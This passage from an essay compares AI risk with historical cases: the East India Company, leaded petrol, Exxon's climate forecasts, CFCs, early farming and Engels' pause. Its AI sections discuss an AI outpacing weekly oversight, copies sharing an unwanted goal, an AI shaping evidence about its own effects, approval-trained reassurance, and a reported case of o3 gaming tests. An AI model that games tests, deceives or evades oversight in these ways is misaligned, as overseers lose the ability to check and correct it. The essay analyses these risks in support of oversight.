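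Other people draw comfort from the comparison. Corporations have helped make people much richer, and laws mostly keep them from doing their worst, so perhaps people could live with AI on similar terms. The main reply, which is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, is that corporations are not superhuman in the ways that matter most. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* distinguishes two kinds of task:

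- **Work that many people can divide up.** Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could.
- **Work that depends on one line of thought.** In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its best Go player, but thousands of colleagues would hardly have improved that player's game, and the company would have lost to the world champion.

Arbital puts business strategy in the second group. A company is usually worse at strategy than its cleverest employee. It also thinks no faster than people do, and it has to hire more people to grow, who must explain things to one another. An AI could run faster on better hardware and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. So the fact that people have survived corporations is weak evidence that they would survive a much more capable AI.

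The political theorist David Runciman seems to disagree about copying. In *The Handover* (2023), he describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents and says that the most important difference from their predecessors is that people can replicate them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except a similar set of institutions, and both are rich. But this kind of replication copies the plan for an organisation, and the founder of a second company still has to find and train the staff. A copy of a trained AI has all the original's skills at once, so Runciman's point does not answer Arbital's.

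The East India Company fits Arbital's account better than Stross's. A determined pursuer of revenue would not have needed a bailout seven years after gaining the right to tax Bengal. The Company got into trouble partly because its employees were enriching themselves at its expense, and its stock fell by more than half between 1769 and 1784. Bengal suffered both because the Company pursued revenue and because it could not control its employees.

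Arbital notes that people inside a company may refuse to go along with something terrible. Even a tobacco company's staff would object to an AI that turned everyone into paperclips. But that AI would harm the staff too. The East India Company's directors lived in London, and the people who starved in Bengal were strangers to them, so having humans in charge gave much weaker protection.

### AI firms as the new Company

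Political scientist Allison Stanger compares AI companies with the East India Company in her September 2025 essay *The AI Raj*, which (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom* quotes at length. She argues that each gain in efficiency is used to justify the next transfer of public power to a private firm, until the firm is doing the state's work. In her view, this process took the Company generations but now takes months. Her main example is Musk's "Department of Government Efficiency", which began with access to federal payment systems in 2025 and within weeks had reportedly gained the ability to alter government databases.

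The East India Company's legal powers grew slowly, but monarchs granted them openly. The Company took control of Bengal in eight years through two conspicuous battles, but London was slow to respond. The record therefore only partly supports Stanger's description of the Company's rise as so gradual that few people at the time noticed power passing to it.

Dalrymple compares the size of the firms, noting that Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, has about 42,000 employees and a market value of more than $5 trillion, close to Germany's annual output. But a market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while GDP measures a single year's output, and Nvidia cannot tax anyone. Dalrymple grants that today's firms have no standing armies or territory, but argues that they are becoming part of the armed forces. He points to June 2025, when the US Army made executives from Palantir,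 Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. Those executives are under the Army's orders, though, whereas Clive commanded the Company's own soldiers.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, makes a similar comparison. It concedes that today's firms may lack the Company's economic and military power, but suggests that they may have greater cultural and political influence.

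Several other differences weaken the comparison with AI firms. American regulators are in the same country as American firms, while the Company's overseers in London were six months away from India. Many of the people AI firms might harm can vote, which Bengalis could not do. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* adds that states have become better at blocking digital services or forcing firms to obey, and that users enjoy the services. It also notes that more than half of Americans own shares, directly or through their pensions, so many users profit from the firms that collect their data.

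This last difference may not be reassuring. If 40% of MPs hesitated to restrain a company whose stock they owned, voters with pensions in technology shares might hesitate too. The Ideas Letter also notes that empires usually ruled through local middlemen who gained from the arrangement, as Mir Jafar did.

Dalrymple concludes that states can master even a corporation with its own army, if they have the political nerve. The history supports this, though the final step took a rebellion. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, would prefer to limit the firms earlier and distrusts overseers that depend on the industry. Facebook paid for an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, and in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg changed the company's rules on speech without consulting the board. Universities rely on AI companies for computing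 power, so their position is rather like that of MPs who held East India Company stock.

Stanger proposes a network of small AI systems run by libraries and other local bodies. Users could take their data elsewhere, and each system would shut down after a few years unless its community voted to renew it. The Company's charter also had an expiry date, but Parliament had no alternative to the Company. The useful part of the plan may therefore be the freedom to leave, because a community with several alternatives can let one system lapse.

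### AI systems as the new Company

In the other comparison, the AI is the agent that escapes control, and the firm that built it is one of its overseers. The main resemblance is that overseers set an agent to work for their benefit, see only part of what it does, and come to depend on what it brings in.

An AI and its developer would not be separated by a six-month voyage, but this difference matters less because speed can have the same effect. If an AI worked 50 times as fast as a person, it would do a year's work in about a week. A developer who checked on it once a week would be about as far behind as the directors in London were. More frequent checks would help only if people, or other systems they trusted, could understand what they saw.

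Lacking an army is also less of an obstacle for an AI than it might seem, since the Company gained a foothold through allies and then paid for its soldiers with Bengal's taxes. But people who own the computers an AI runs on have more control over it than Parliament had over an army in India.

The biggest difference between the Company and an AI system is that the Company consisted of people. Courts could try them, and directors could dismiss and replace them. Thurlow's complaint that corporations have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn applies even better to an AI, which contains no person to put on trial. This difference barely affects the comparison with AI firms, whose executives can go to prison. For AI systems it removes a check, though the Company's record suggests that the check was weak. Clive kept his fortune, the Lords acquitted Hastings, and Wellesley's conquests outlasted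 his recall.

Replacing people helped in 1858. Most of the Company's remaining soldiers and officials went to work for the Crown, because they had served for pay and had no particular attachment to the Company, but about 10,000 European soldiers took their discharge after a dispute over the terms. An AI might also accept new instructions, and developers can retrain every copy of a system at once, which nobody could do with the Company's staff. But if the AI had a goal of its own, every copy would share that goal, and a change of owner would not change it.

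The two comparisons could also merge. Stross observes that companies employ a person only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would still have owners and a few executives, but far fewer people who could refuse an order, give evidence to an inquiry or go to work for a new employer.

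## Delayed effects and disputed evidence: leaded petrol, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

Harm that appears decades after its cause and affects many people slightly is easy to miss and easy to deny, especially when those who profit from it also fund the research. Under these conditions, leaded petrol stayed on sale for almost a century, and fossil fuels are still on sale. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer might have stayed on sale too, but governments agreed to phase them out.

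### A warning from the factories

An engine knocks when its fuel ignites too early, which wastes power and damages the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented knocking. Kovarik (2005) points out in *ETHYL* that Midgley's laboratory had already found other additives that worked. But treating a gallon with lead cost only a penny, and Midgley calculated that the company could make three cents on each gallon sold.

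People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. When the US Public Health Service asked whether leaded petrol might endanger the public, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923. The companies called the fuel "Ethyl" and left the word "lead" off the label.

In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, snatching at imaginary insects. Five died within a week. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the known deaths at the three plants making the lead additive at between 13 and 15, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. Midgley poured a liquid over his hands in front of reporters to try to show that the additive was harmless, and blamed the workers for not following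 instructions.

The deaths were a warning shot, and people responded to it. But they drew attention to the sudden poisoning of workers, which safer factories could prevent. Small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes endangered everyone else. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in April 1925 that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

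### Kehoe's rule

The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925 to decide what to do about leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised on the industry's behalf that the companies would stop selling it at once if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard. But he said nobody should throw away such a valuable product because of an opinion. A doctor from a New York hospital suggested the opposite rule, that the fuel should stay off the market until someone had shown it to be safe.

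Kehoe's rule prevailed. In January 1926, a committee of seven experts reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might reveal slower kinds of poisoning, and asked for the research to continue. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) recounts that the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left that research to the industry.

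Under this rule, uncertainty always favoured the seller. The companies could keep selling the fuel until someone proved it was harmful, and the public carried the whole risk in the meantime.

Kehoe's rule had a reasonable argument behind it. An industry scientist wrote in 1975 that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, and that a society that demanded such proof would have to give up a great deal. But critics could ask for good evidence of safety without asking for certainty. The rule was especially dangerous because the companies also controlled most of the research that might have proved them wrong.

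The industry built Kehoe a laboratory and paid nearly all his salary. For the next fifty years, Needleman writes, almost all the money for research on lead came from industry, and most of it went to Kehoe. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including factory workers who did not handle the additive and villagers outside Mexico City, and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body. But the workers had breathed the air of a lead plant and the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead, so he had no unexposed people for comparison.

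He also treated poisoning as something a person either had or did not have. He told the Senate in 1966 that young children did not develop lead poisoning with less than about 80 micrograms of lead in 100 grams of blood. That is more than twenty times the level at which American doctors are now advised to follow up a child.

Kehoe may well have believed all this. He recommended publishing the paper that did most to discredit him, because he thought it would expose its author's ignorance.

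### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead to measure the age of the earth, but he kept finding too much of it in his samples. He traced the excess to the chemicals, equipment and air in the laboratory, so he built a much cleaner one. Other researchers had missed the problem because their laboratories were contaminated too.

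Patterson looked for samples from places and times that industry had not reached. He measured lead in deep-sea fish, in mummies from before the iron age, and in Greenland ice, whose layers he could date. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. He argued that the levels Kehoe had called normal were common but not natural.

Patterson told Needleman that men from the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, then offered him research money in return for favourable results. Patterson refused, and later lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. When the National Research Council set up a panel on airborne lead in about 1970, it left him out and had industry scientists write important parts of the report.

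American regulators acted before the science was settled. In February 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains that the agency read the Clean Air Act as letting it act without irrefutable evidence of harm. In effect, it had dropped Kehoe's rule. Separately, carmakers needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, which they began fitting to clean up other exhaust gases. A court upheld the limits in 1976. Average lead levels in American children's blood fell by about three quarters between 1978 and the 1990s.

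Producers kept fighting elsewhere. In New Zealand the additive maker Octel ran newspaper advertisements headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. The advertisements had some basis, since high-octane unleaded petrol was expected to produce more benzene, but leaded petrol also contained likely carcinogens. In late 1994 the energy minister began to waver over the phase-out.

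In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That figure is necessarily rough and comes from the UN agency that led the campaign.

### How to lose 824 million IQ points

The best-known estimate of what lead did to Americans' intelligence comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They worked it out in four steps:

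1. They took blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016, and sorted the results into seven bands.
2. No such surveys existed for 1940 to 1975. For those years they used petrol sales, assuming that lead in petrol and lead in blood had been related in the same way as between 1976 and 1993.
3. They combined these results with population records to estimate how many people alive in 2015 had fallen into each band as children.
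4. They gave each band an IQ loss, taken from earlier studies of children in several countries, multiplied it by the number of people, and added up the results.

The total loss from lead exposure was 824,097,690 IQ points, or 2.6 for each of the 318 million people in the United States. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five had an average blood lead level of 20.8 micrograms per decilitre, compared with 14.9 among white children.

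The total is an estimate and isn't accurate to nine digits. Much of it is based on blood lead levels that the researchers had to infer, and it covers childhood lead exposure from every source, including paint and pipes. It also depends on the earlier studies having separated the effect of lead from the effects of poverty. But even if the true loss were half as large, it would be more than 400 million points.

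A child who lost six IQ points had no way of knowing it, and neither did a teacher, but the same loss across a population is serious. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone loses 5.9 points, that share more than doubles, to 5.4%. Average scores in the United States were meanwhile rising by about three points a decade for other reasons, which would have hidden the loss from anyone who watched only the average.

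The effects also outlasted the use of leaded petrol. McFarland and colleagues project that Americans alive in 2030 will still be missing a combined 709 million IQ points. The damage may extend beyond IQ, as Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that McFarland also estimates a population-wide shift in two personality traits, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

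### A twenty-year delay

Simple arithmetic shows the effect of delay even when people eventually act. Suppose an industry emits one unit of a pollutant every year, and each unit does its harm 20 years later. The first harm appears in year 20. The industry disputes the evidence for ten years, so people don't accept that the harm is real until year 30. Emissions then fall evenly to zero by year 40.

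| Year | Units emitted so far | Units that have done harm | Units emitted but yet to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 60 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The industry emits 35 units in all. When people accept the harm in year 30, only 10 units have taken effect. The industry has already emitted 20 of the remaining 25 and emits the last 5 during the phase-out, so even an immediate ban would prevent only those 5.

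Harm also continues at the full rate until year 50, twenty years after people decided to act. In year 45 a critic could truthfully say that the phase-out had cost a lot and that nothing had improved.

The ten years of dispute add 40% to the total harm. If people had accepted the harm as soon as it appeared, in year 20, and taken the same ten years to phase out emissions, the total would have been 25 units instead of 35. The industry could cause this increase by prolonging the dispute, without winning it.

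Growth in emissions makes the problem worse. If emissions have long been doubling every ten years and the harm takes twenty years to appear, only a quarter of what the industry has emitted so far has done its harm, and people would be judging the danger by that quarter.

Lead levels in blood fell quickly once petrol contained less lead, but the damage to children who had already grown up with it remained. Carbon dioxide causes most of its warming within about a decade, but much of it stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to the last. In both cases, years of argument still allowed harm that nobody could easily undo.

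### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Oil companies had good evidence early on about their product's effect on the climate. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil. They found 16 projections of future temperatures, made between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the temperatures that followed.

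Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Twelve did after allowing for the difference between actual carbon dioxide levels and those the scientists had assumed. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in projections by university and government scientists.

They also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 100% means a perfect match, and zero means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67%. The projections that climate scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

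In public, however, the company manufactured doubt, meaning that it deliberately tried to make the evidence look weaker than it was. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, though the company's own scientists had been making them for more than twenty years.

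Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against investing in them. This is a reason to read their account of the company's motives with some care. It matters less for the projections, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

A more important limit is that ExxonMobil was never the only one with this knowledge. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers, and university scientists were reaching the same conclusions. Kehoe had been able to keep the main evidence from being gathered, whereas ExxonMobil could only dispute evidence that other people already had.

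Clarke uses climate change as an example of genuine ambiguity, since scientists did not agree until the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to warming. Some of the ambiguity was genuine. Exxon's own scientists expected the human effect to become detectable only around 2000, so in 1980 nobody could yet check their forecast. But the company kept stressing uncertainty until at least the early 2010s, long after the forecast had come true.

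Clarke also reports that BP, Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union between 2010 and 2020 to weaken climate laws. That is roughly €25 million a year, split among five of the world's largest companies. Even a short delay to a costly law could save them many times that amount, though the spending figure doesn't show how much the lobbying achieved.

### The ozone layer

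Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which replaced the poisonous or flammable gases in early refrigerators. In 1930 he breathed some in and blew out a candle to show that they were safe. This time the demonstration was honest, because CFCs are safe to breathe in small amounts, but nobody had considered what they might do high in the atmosphere.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs and a former partner in the leaded petrol business, made a promise much like Kehoe's, that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were endangering health in this way.

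The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but their use in refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids kept growing. In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Satellite pictures of the ozone "hole" soon appeared around the world.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The treaty required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence still did not justify keeping the company's promise to stop making them. Less than two weeks later, a review led by NASA found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making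 CFCs. The company had also resumed its search for substitutes, which it could expect to sell.

Later agreements turned the cuts into a full phase-out, in 1996 for richer countries and 2010 for the rest, and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. According to the 2022 assessment for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs last for decades, so even with a successful treaty, full recovery will take almost eighty years from its signing.

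### Why CFCs were easier to stop

Leaded petrol makes the comparison between CFCs and fossil fuels more informative, because it has something in common with both:

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies, with DuPont making about a quarter | Very few makers of the additive | Thousands of companies and many governments |
| Substitutes | In sight for most uses by the late 1980s | Known in the 1920s | Good for electricity and cars, harder for some industries |
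| Visible signal | The Antarctic hole | Little once the factories were safer | Gradual warming, at first hard to tell from natural variation |
| Cost of stopping | Low | Low | High, because most of the world's energy comes from them |
| From early warning to firm control | 13 years | About 50 years in the United States | Still incomplete |

Cost explains much of the difference between the responses to CFCs and fossil fuels. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared US government estimates of the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits. By those estimates, cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion, and the benefits were so large that it would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined, so for the United States, at least, it was hardly a collective action problem. By contrast, a country that cuts its carbon emissions alone pays the whole cost and receives only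 a small part of the benefit.

Low cost, few producers and available substitutes did not prevent the harm from leaded petrol. Having few producers makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes it easier for one of them to pay for nearly all the research. With CFCs, independent scientists were studying the ozone layer from the start, and they then found an alarming hole in it that anyone could see on a map. Governments had also become more willing to regulate, whereas in 1925 the US Surgeon General told a conference on leaded petrol that no federal law would let his service restrict the lead additive even if it proved harmful.

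Health Policy Watch's *Global campaign that ended leaded petrol can provide lessons* reported that, after leaded petrol ended, the head of the UN Environment Programme said the same approach should be used against fossil fuels. The campaign shows that poorer countries can act quickly with technical help. But refineries ended leaded petrol by changing an additive, and drivers could keep driving, while giving up fossil fuels means replacing the fuel itself.

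The CFC case is also encouraging about warning shots. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, but Molina and Rowland had given scientists a theory to test eleven years before anyone reported one. Clarke similarly recommends that a clear and reputable body of work describe in advance what early warning signs from AI would look like, and that institutions be ready to act on them.

### Evidence about AI

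AI has some of the features that made CFCs easier to control and some that make fossil fuels hard to control. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, but many people and businesses use them, and stopping will become more disruptive as they come to rely on these systems. Once a developer publishes a trained model for anyone to download, it loses control over who runs it.

Outsiders can test an AI's behaviour much more easily than anyone could measure lead in 1925. METR, for example, found OpenAI's o3 gaming its tests. But such tests take hours or days and are suited to finding faults in the system. To find out whether years of using AI make people worse at their jobs or easier to manipulate, researchers would need to follow large numbers of users over time, and the companies hold the most detailed records of what those users do. If the companies also pay for most of the studies,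 the researchers will be in a position uncomfortably close to Kehoe's. Public money and a right to see the records would help, and both are easier to arrange before there is a dispute.

Harm from AI may also be harder to trace than harm from CFCs or lead. CFCs have almost no natural sources, so when emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists could trace much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air. Lead leaves a record in ice and bone. If AI changed public opinion or the skill of young doctors, the change would leave no chemical trace and would have many other possible causes.

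Comparison groups will also become scarce. People who never use AI will still read text written by it and work for organisations that depend on it, much as Kehoe's supposedly unexposed workers breathed the air of the lead plant. Patterson avoided this problem by using samples from before the contamination. Researchers could collect a similar baseline now, while AI still has a limited role in many institutions, by testing people's skills and recording how institutions make decisions. It may be too late to do this in ten years.

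### When an AI shapes the evidence

A company that wants to create doubt has to work through people, who keep records. Exxon's scientists wrote down what they believed, and journalists published their memos in 2015. An AI that misled people about its effects might have no colleagues who knew the truth. Its developer could log everything it wrote, which would be a more complete record than anyone has for Kehoe, but somebody would have to read the logs and understand them.

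An AI could also influence more of the research process than ExxonMobil did. ExxonMobil disputed climate scientists' findings, but it did not take their temperature measurements. If researchers use AI to collect data, analyse them and summarise the results, a biased system could skew the findings before anyone could dispute them. Clarke expects AI systems pursuing simple targets would become better at persuasion and deception as the gap grew between how things are and how they appear.

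An AI system could delay action without any plan to deceive. If it is trained to give answers that people approve of, it may learn to reassure them, including about AI. It would not even have to convince anyone of a falsehood, because, as Clarke points out, misinformation can prevent collective action merely by splitting the attention of the people trying to understand a problem. A ten-year delay has the same effect whether it results from a company's advertisements or from general confusion.

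AI could also make this kind of deception harder. Kehoe's claims survived for forty years partly because almost nobody else had the money to check them. With AI, a small research group could reanalyse a company's data or read thousands of internal documents in a few days, and could use a rival company's system to do it.

That check works only if the systems do not share a bias. Before Patterson, laboratories that measured lead could confirm one another's results because all were contaminated. AI systems trained on similar data and rewarded for similar answers might likewise agree because they share a bias, so researchers will need some measurements that do not depend on AI.

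## Changes that could not be undone: farming and the factory

Countries could give up leaded petrol because drivers could manage without it, but farming and factory work were much harder to give up. Both seem to have left many people worse off for generations, but they spread anyway, and soon too many people depended on them for societies to go back. Clarke uses farming as a precedent for lock-in, and other writers cite both changes as a warning about AI.

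### Less food for an hour's work

People began to grow cereals about 12,000 years ago. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles tested the obvious explanation, that farming was an easier way to get food. Using records of recent foragers and farmers, he compared how much food people get for an hour's work by foraging and by growing cereals with hand tools. He counted grinding the grain as part of the farmers' work and subtracted seed and storage losses from their output.

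Foragers averaged 1,662 kilocalories an hour and farmers 1,041, or 63% as much. Farming was also riskier, because farmers relied on a few crops while foragers ate many wild species. A bad year does more harm than a good year does good, so Bowles deducted 8% from the farmers' output for risk and 2% from the foragers'. After a small deduction for the wait between sowing and eating, the farmers' return was 58% of the foragers'.

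Recent farmers are an imperfect stand-in for the first ones, but most of the known biases favour farming. Recent farmers had metal tools and much better crops, and farming societies had long since pushed foragers off the richest land. Early farmers probably had more land each, so Bowles raised the farmers' figures by 8% to adjust for this. A bigger weakness is that the foragers' returns varied widely and came from few groups. If there were no real difference, the chance of a gap this large would be less than 1 in 200 by one statistical test, but about 1 in 13 by another.

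If farming paid so badly, why did anyone start? Bowles's answer is that a forager who farms a little gives up only the least rewarding foraging. Suppose that a family forages for six hours a day and gets 2,700 kilocalories in the best hour, then 2,300, 1,900, 1,500, 1,000 and finally 600. An hour of farming yields 1,050. If the family always gives up its worst foraging hours first, the totals are:

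| Hours spent farming | Kilocalories a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,450 |
| 2 | 10,500 |
| 3 | 10,050 |
| 4 | 9,200 |
| 5 | 7,950 |
| 6 | 6,300 |

One or two hours of farming make the family better off, but farming full time reduces its food by more than a third. The numbers are invented, except for the final ratio, which matches Bowles's. The example shows why many groups could farm a little for thousands of years without farming full time, and why the move to full-time farming needs another explanation.

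### More people and no way back

Bowles suggests that full-time farming was worth the effort in a few places, where the soil was good or wild food was scarce. Those farmers then multiplied, because they moved around less than foragers, which made children easier to raise, and because fields could feed more people than the same area of wild land. Their stores and animals were worth stealing, so they had reason to arm themselves. Their numbers helped them take over their neighbours' land, even from foragers who might have eaten better than they did.

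Population growth also made it harder to return to foraging. Suppose that a valley can feed 100 people by foraging or 1,000 by farming. A hundred people take up farming there, and their numbers grow by 0.5% a year:

| Years of farming | People | Share whom foraging could not feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None |
| 50 | 128 | 22% |
| 100 | 165 | 39% |
| 200 | 271 | 63% |
| 300 | 446 | 78% |
| 460 | 992 | 90% |

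The village's move to farming could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. The founders could give up farming, and so could their grandchildren if some of them moved away. After 200 years, giving it up would force nearly two-thirds of the villagers to leave or starve, and the neighbouring valleys might be full of farmers too. By then few people would know which wild plants were safe to eat or how to follow game over long distances, because parents had stopped teaching skills that nobody used.

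The historical record supports the view that this process started slowly. According to *Spread of the cycles*, early farming was reversible, and some groups went back to foraging. Farming became irreversible as populations grew denser, perhaps many generations after the first fields. It also arose independently at least six times, so its spread was probably not the result of one unlucky choice. Farming made people newly dependent on the harvest, and *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes famine as a lasting threat from this period onwards.

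### What the skeletons show

Since the 1980s, most studies of skeletons have found that people became shorter when they took up farming, though *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* notes occasional exceptions. Children who are hungry or often ill grow less, so height is a rough measure of childhood health. But height also depends on genes, and migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so their skeletons might be shorter because of ancestry rather than poor health.

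Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They assembled data on 167 prehistoric Europeans with both ancient DNA and a height estimate from their bones. Of these, 46 lived in the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, and 23 lived earlier. For each person, they compared the height estimated from the bones with the height predicted from the genes.

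By this measure, Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than the earlier foragers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. When the researchers also allowed for broader differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and the chance rose to 12%. The second test may have corrected for genes twice, but the first may have corrected too little, because the genetic score explained only 8% of the variation in height.

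A larger study, *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (2025), suggests a smaller effect. It used the thigh bones of 659 people from across western Eurasia and found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and that genes explained at least part of the difference. An earlier analysis of DNA, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, had also found that the height predicted from people's genes fell sharply when farming arrived. Poor food and disease therefore probably did reduce height in Europe, but only by a small amount.

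Hunger is only one possible cause. Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that living close to animals and to one another could have made farmers ill even if they had enough to eat. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* proposes that early farmers around the Mediterranean may have been smaller because women had children more often and their bodies put energy into reproduction instead of growth.

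Skeletons can also mislead about a population's health, because the marks that hunger and disease may leave on bone take time to form. A child who dies within days of falling ill leaves an unmarked skeleton. Suppose 100 children fall seriously ill in each of two villages. In the first, 60 die quickly and 40 recover with marked bones. In the second, 20 die quickly and 80 recover with marked bones. Once everyone has died, 40% of the skeletons in the first village have marks, compared with 80% in the second. The second village looks sicker, although the first lost three times as many children. The anthropologist James Wood and colleagues named this problem the osteological paradox in 1992.

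Age at death has a similar problem. A growing village has many children, so children make up more of its dead even if each child is as likely to survive as before. Farmers had more children than foragers, which would make their health look worse in cemetery data. Adult height is somewhat more reliable, though the weakest children may have died before they finished growing. In the data from Marciniak and colleagues, 14 of 18 Neolithic skeletons had at least one mark of childhood stress, but so did 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age, when people's height had largely recovered.

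The paradox does not affect Bowles's estimate, because it does not use skeletons. Overall, the evidence suggests that many early farmers worked harder for a narrower and riskier diet, but it is much less clear how far their health declined.

### Engels' pause

The factory spread through Britain within a few generations, and people left records of wages and prices. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, described a long period in which output grew much faster than wages. He named it after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen's figures compare it with the period that followed:

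| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew 12% over sixty years, or about 0.2% a year, so a person could work from childhood to old age and see almost no improvement. Over the full 120 years, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold. Workers eventually received most of the gain, but only after those who had worked through the pause had died.

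Allen argues that the new machines and towns needed a lot of capital, most of which came from the savings of people who earned profits. Profits therefore took a growing share of income while the capital was building up. Once there was enough, wages began to rise with output.

Wages also don't measure the danger of living in the new towns. William Farr, a government statistician, calculated that a child born in Surrey in 1841 could expect to live 45 years, compared with 26 in Liverpool. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney later estimated that life expectancy in the large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. Towns had been deadly long before factories, but industry drew far more people into them.

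Economic historians still disagree about how much real wages rose. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that they nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, using new figures for earnings and prices, concluded in 1998 that the living standard of the average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark has since argued that growth was faster than Feinstein thought, while Allen has argued for figures close to Feinstein's. Much of the dispute is about what workers paid for food, rent and clothes, because a small change in the price index can add or remove decades of measured wage growth.

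In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejected the gloomy reading in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. ITIF worries that a false story about the past will lead politicians to slow AI down. Its main evidence is an article that found large gains for workers after 1820. The article appears to be Lindert and Williamson's, so it is best read alongside Feinstein's later estimate.

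ITIF also cites a finding that labour's share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870. But those dates cover the last twenty years of Allen's pause and the first thirty of the recovery, so a fall and a later rise could have cancelled out. ITIF has a stronger point that output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, or at most 27% in total, and that war debts and bad harvests also held incomes down. If so, factory owners took less from workers than Allen's account suggests, because there was less to take. This is a good reply to anyone who blames greedy capitalists, but it does little to show that workers became better off quickly. ITIF also tells readers to distrust the phrase "Engels' pause" because Engels said it, but Allen coined it.

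### Skills that people stop practising

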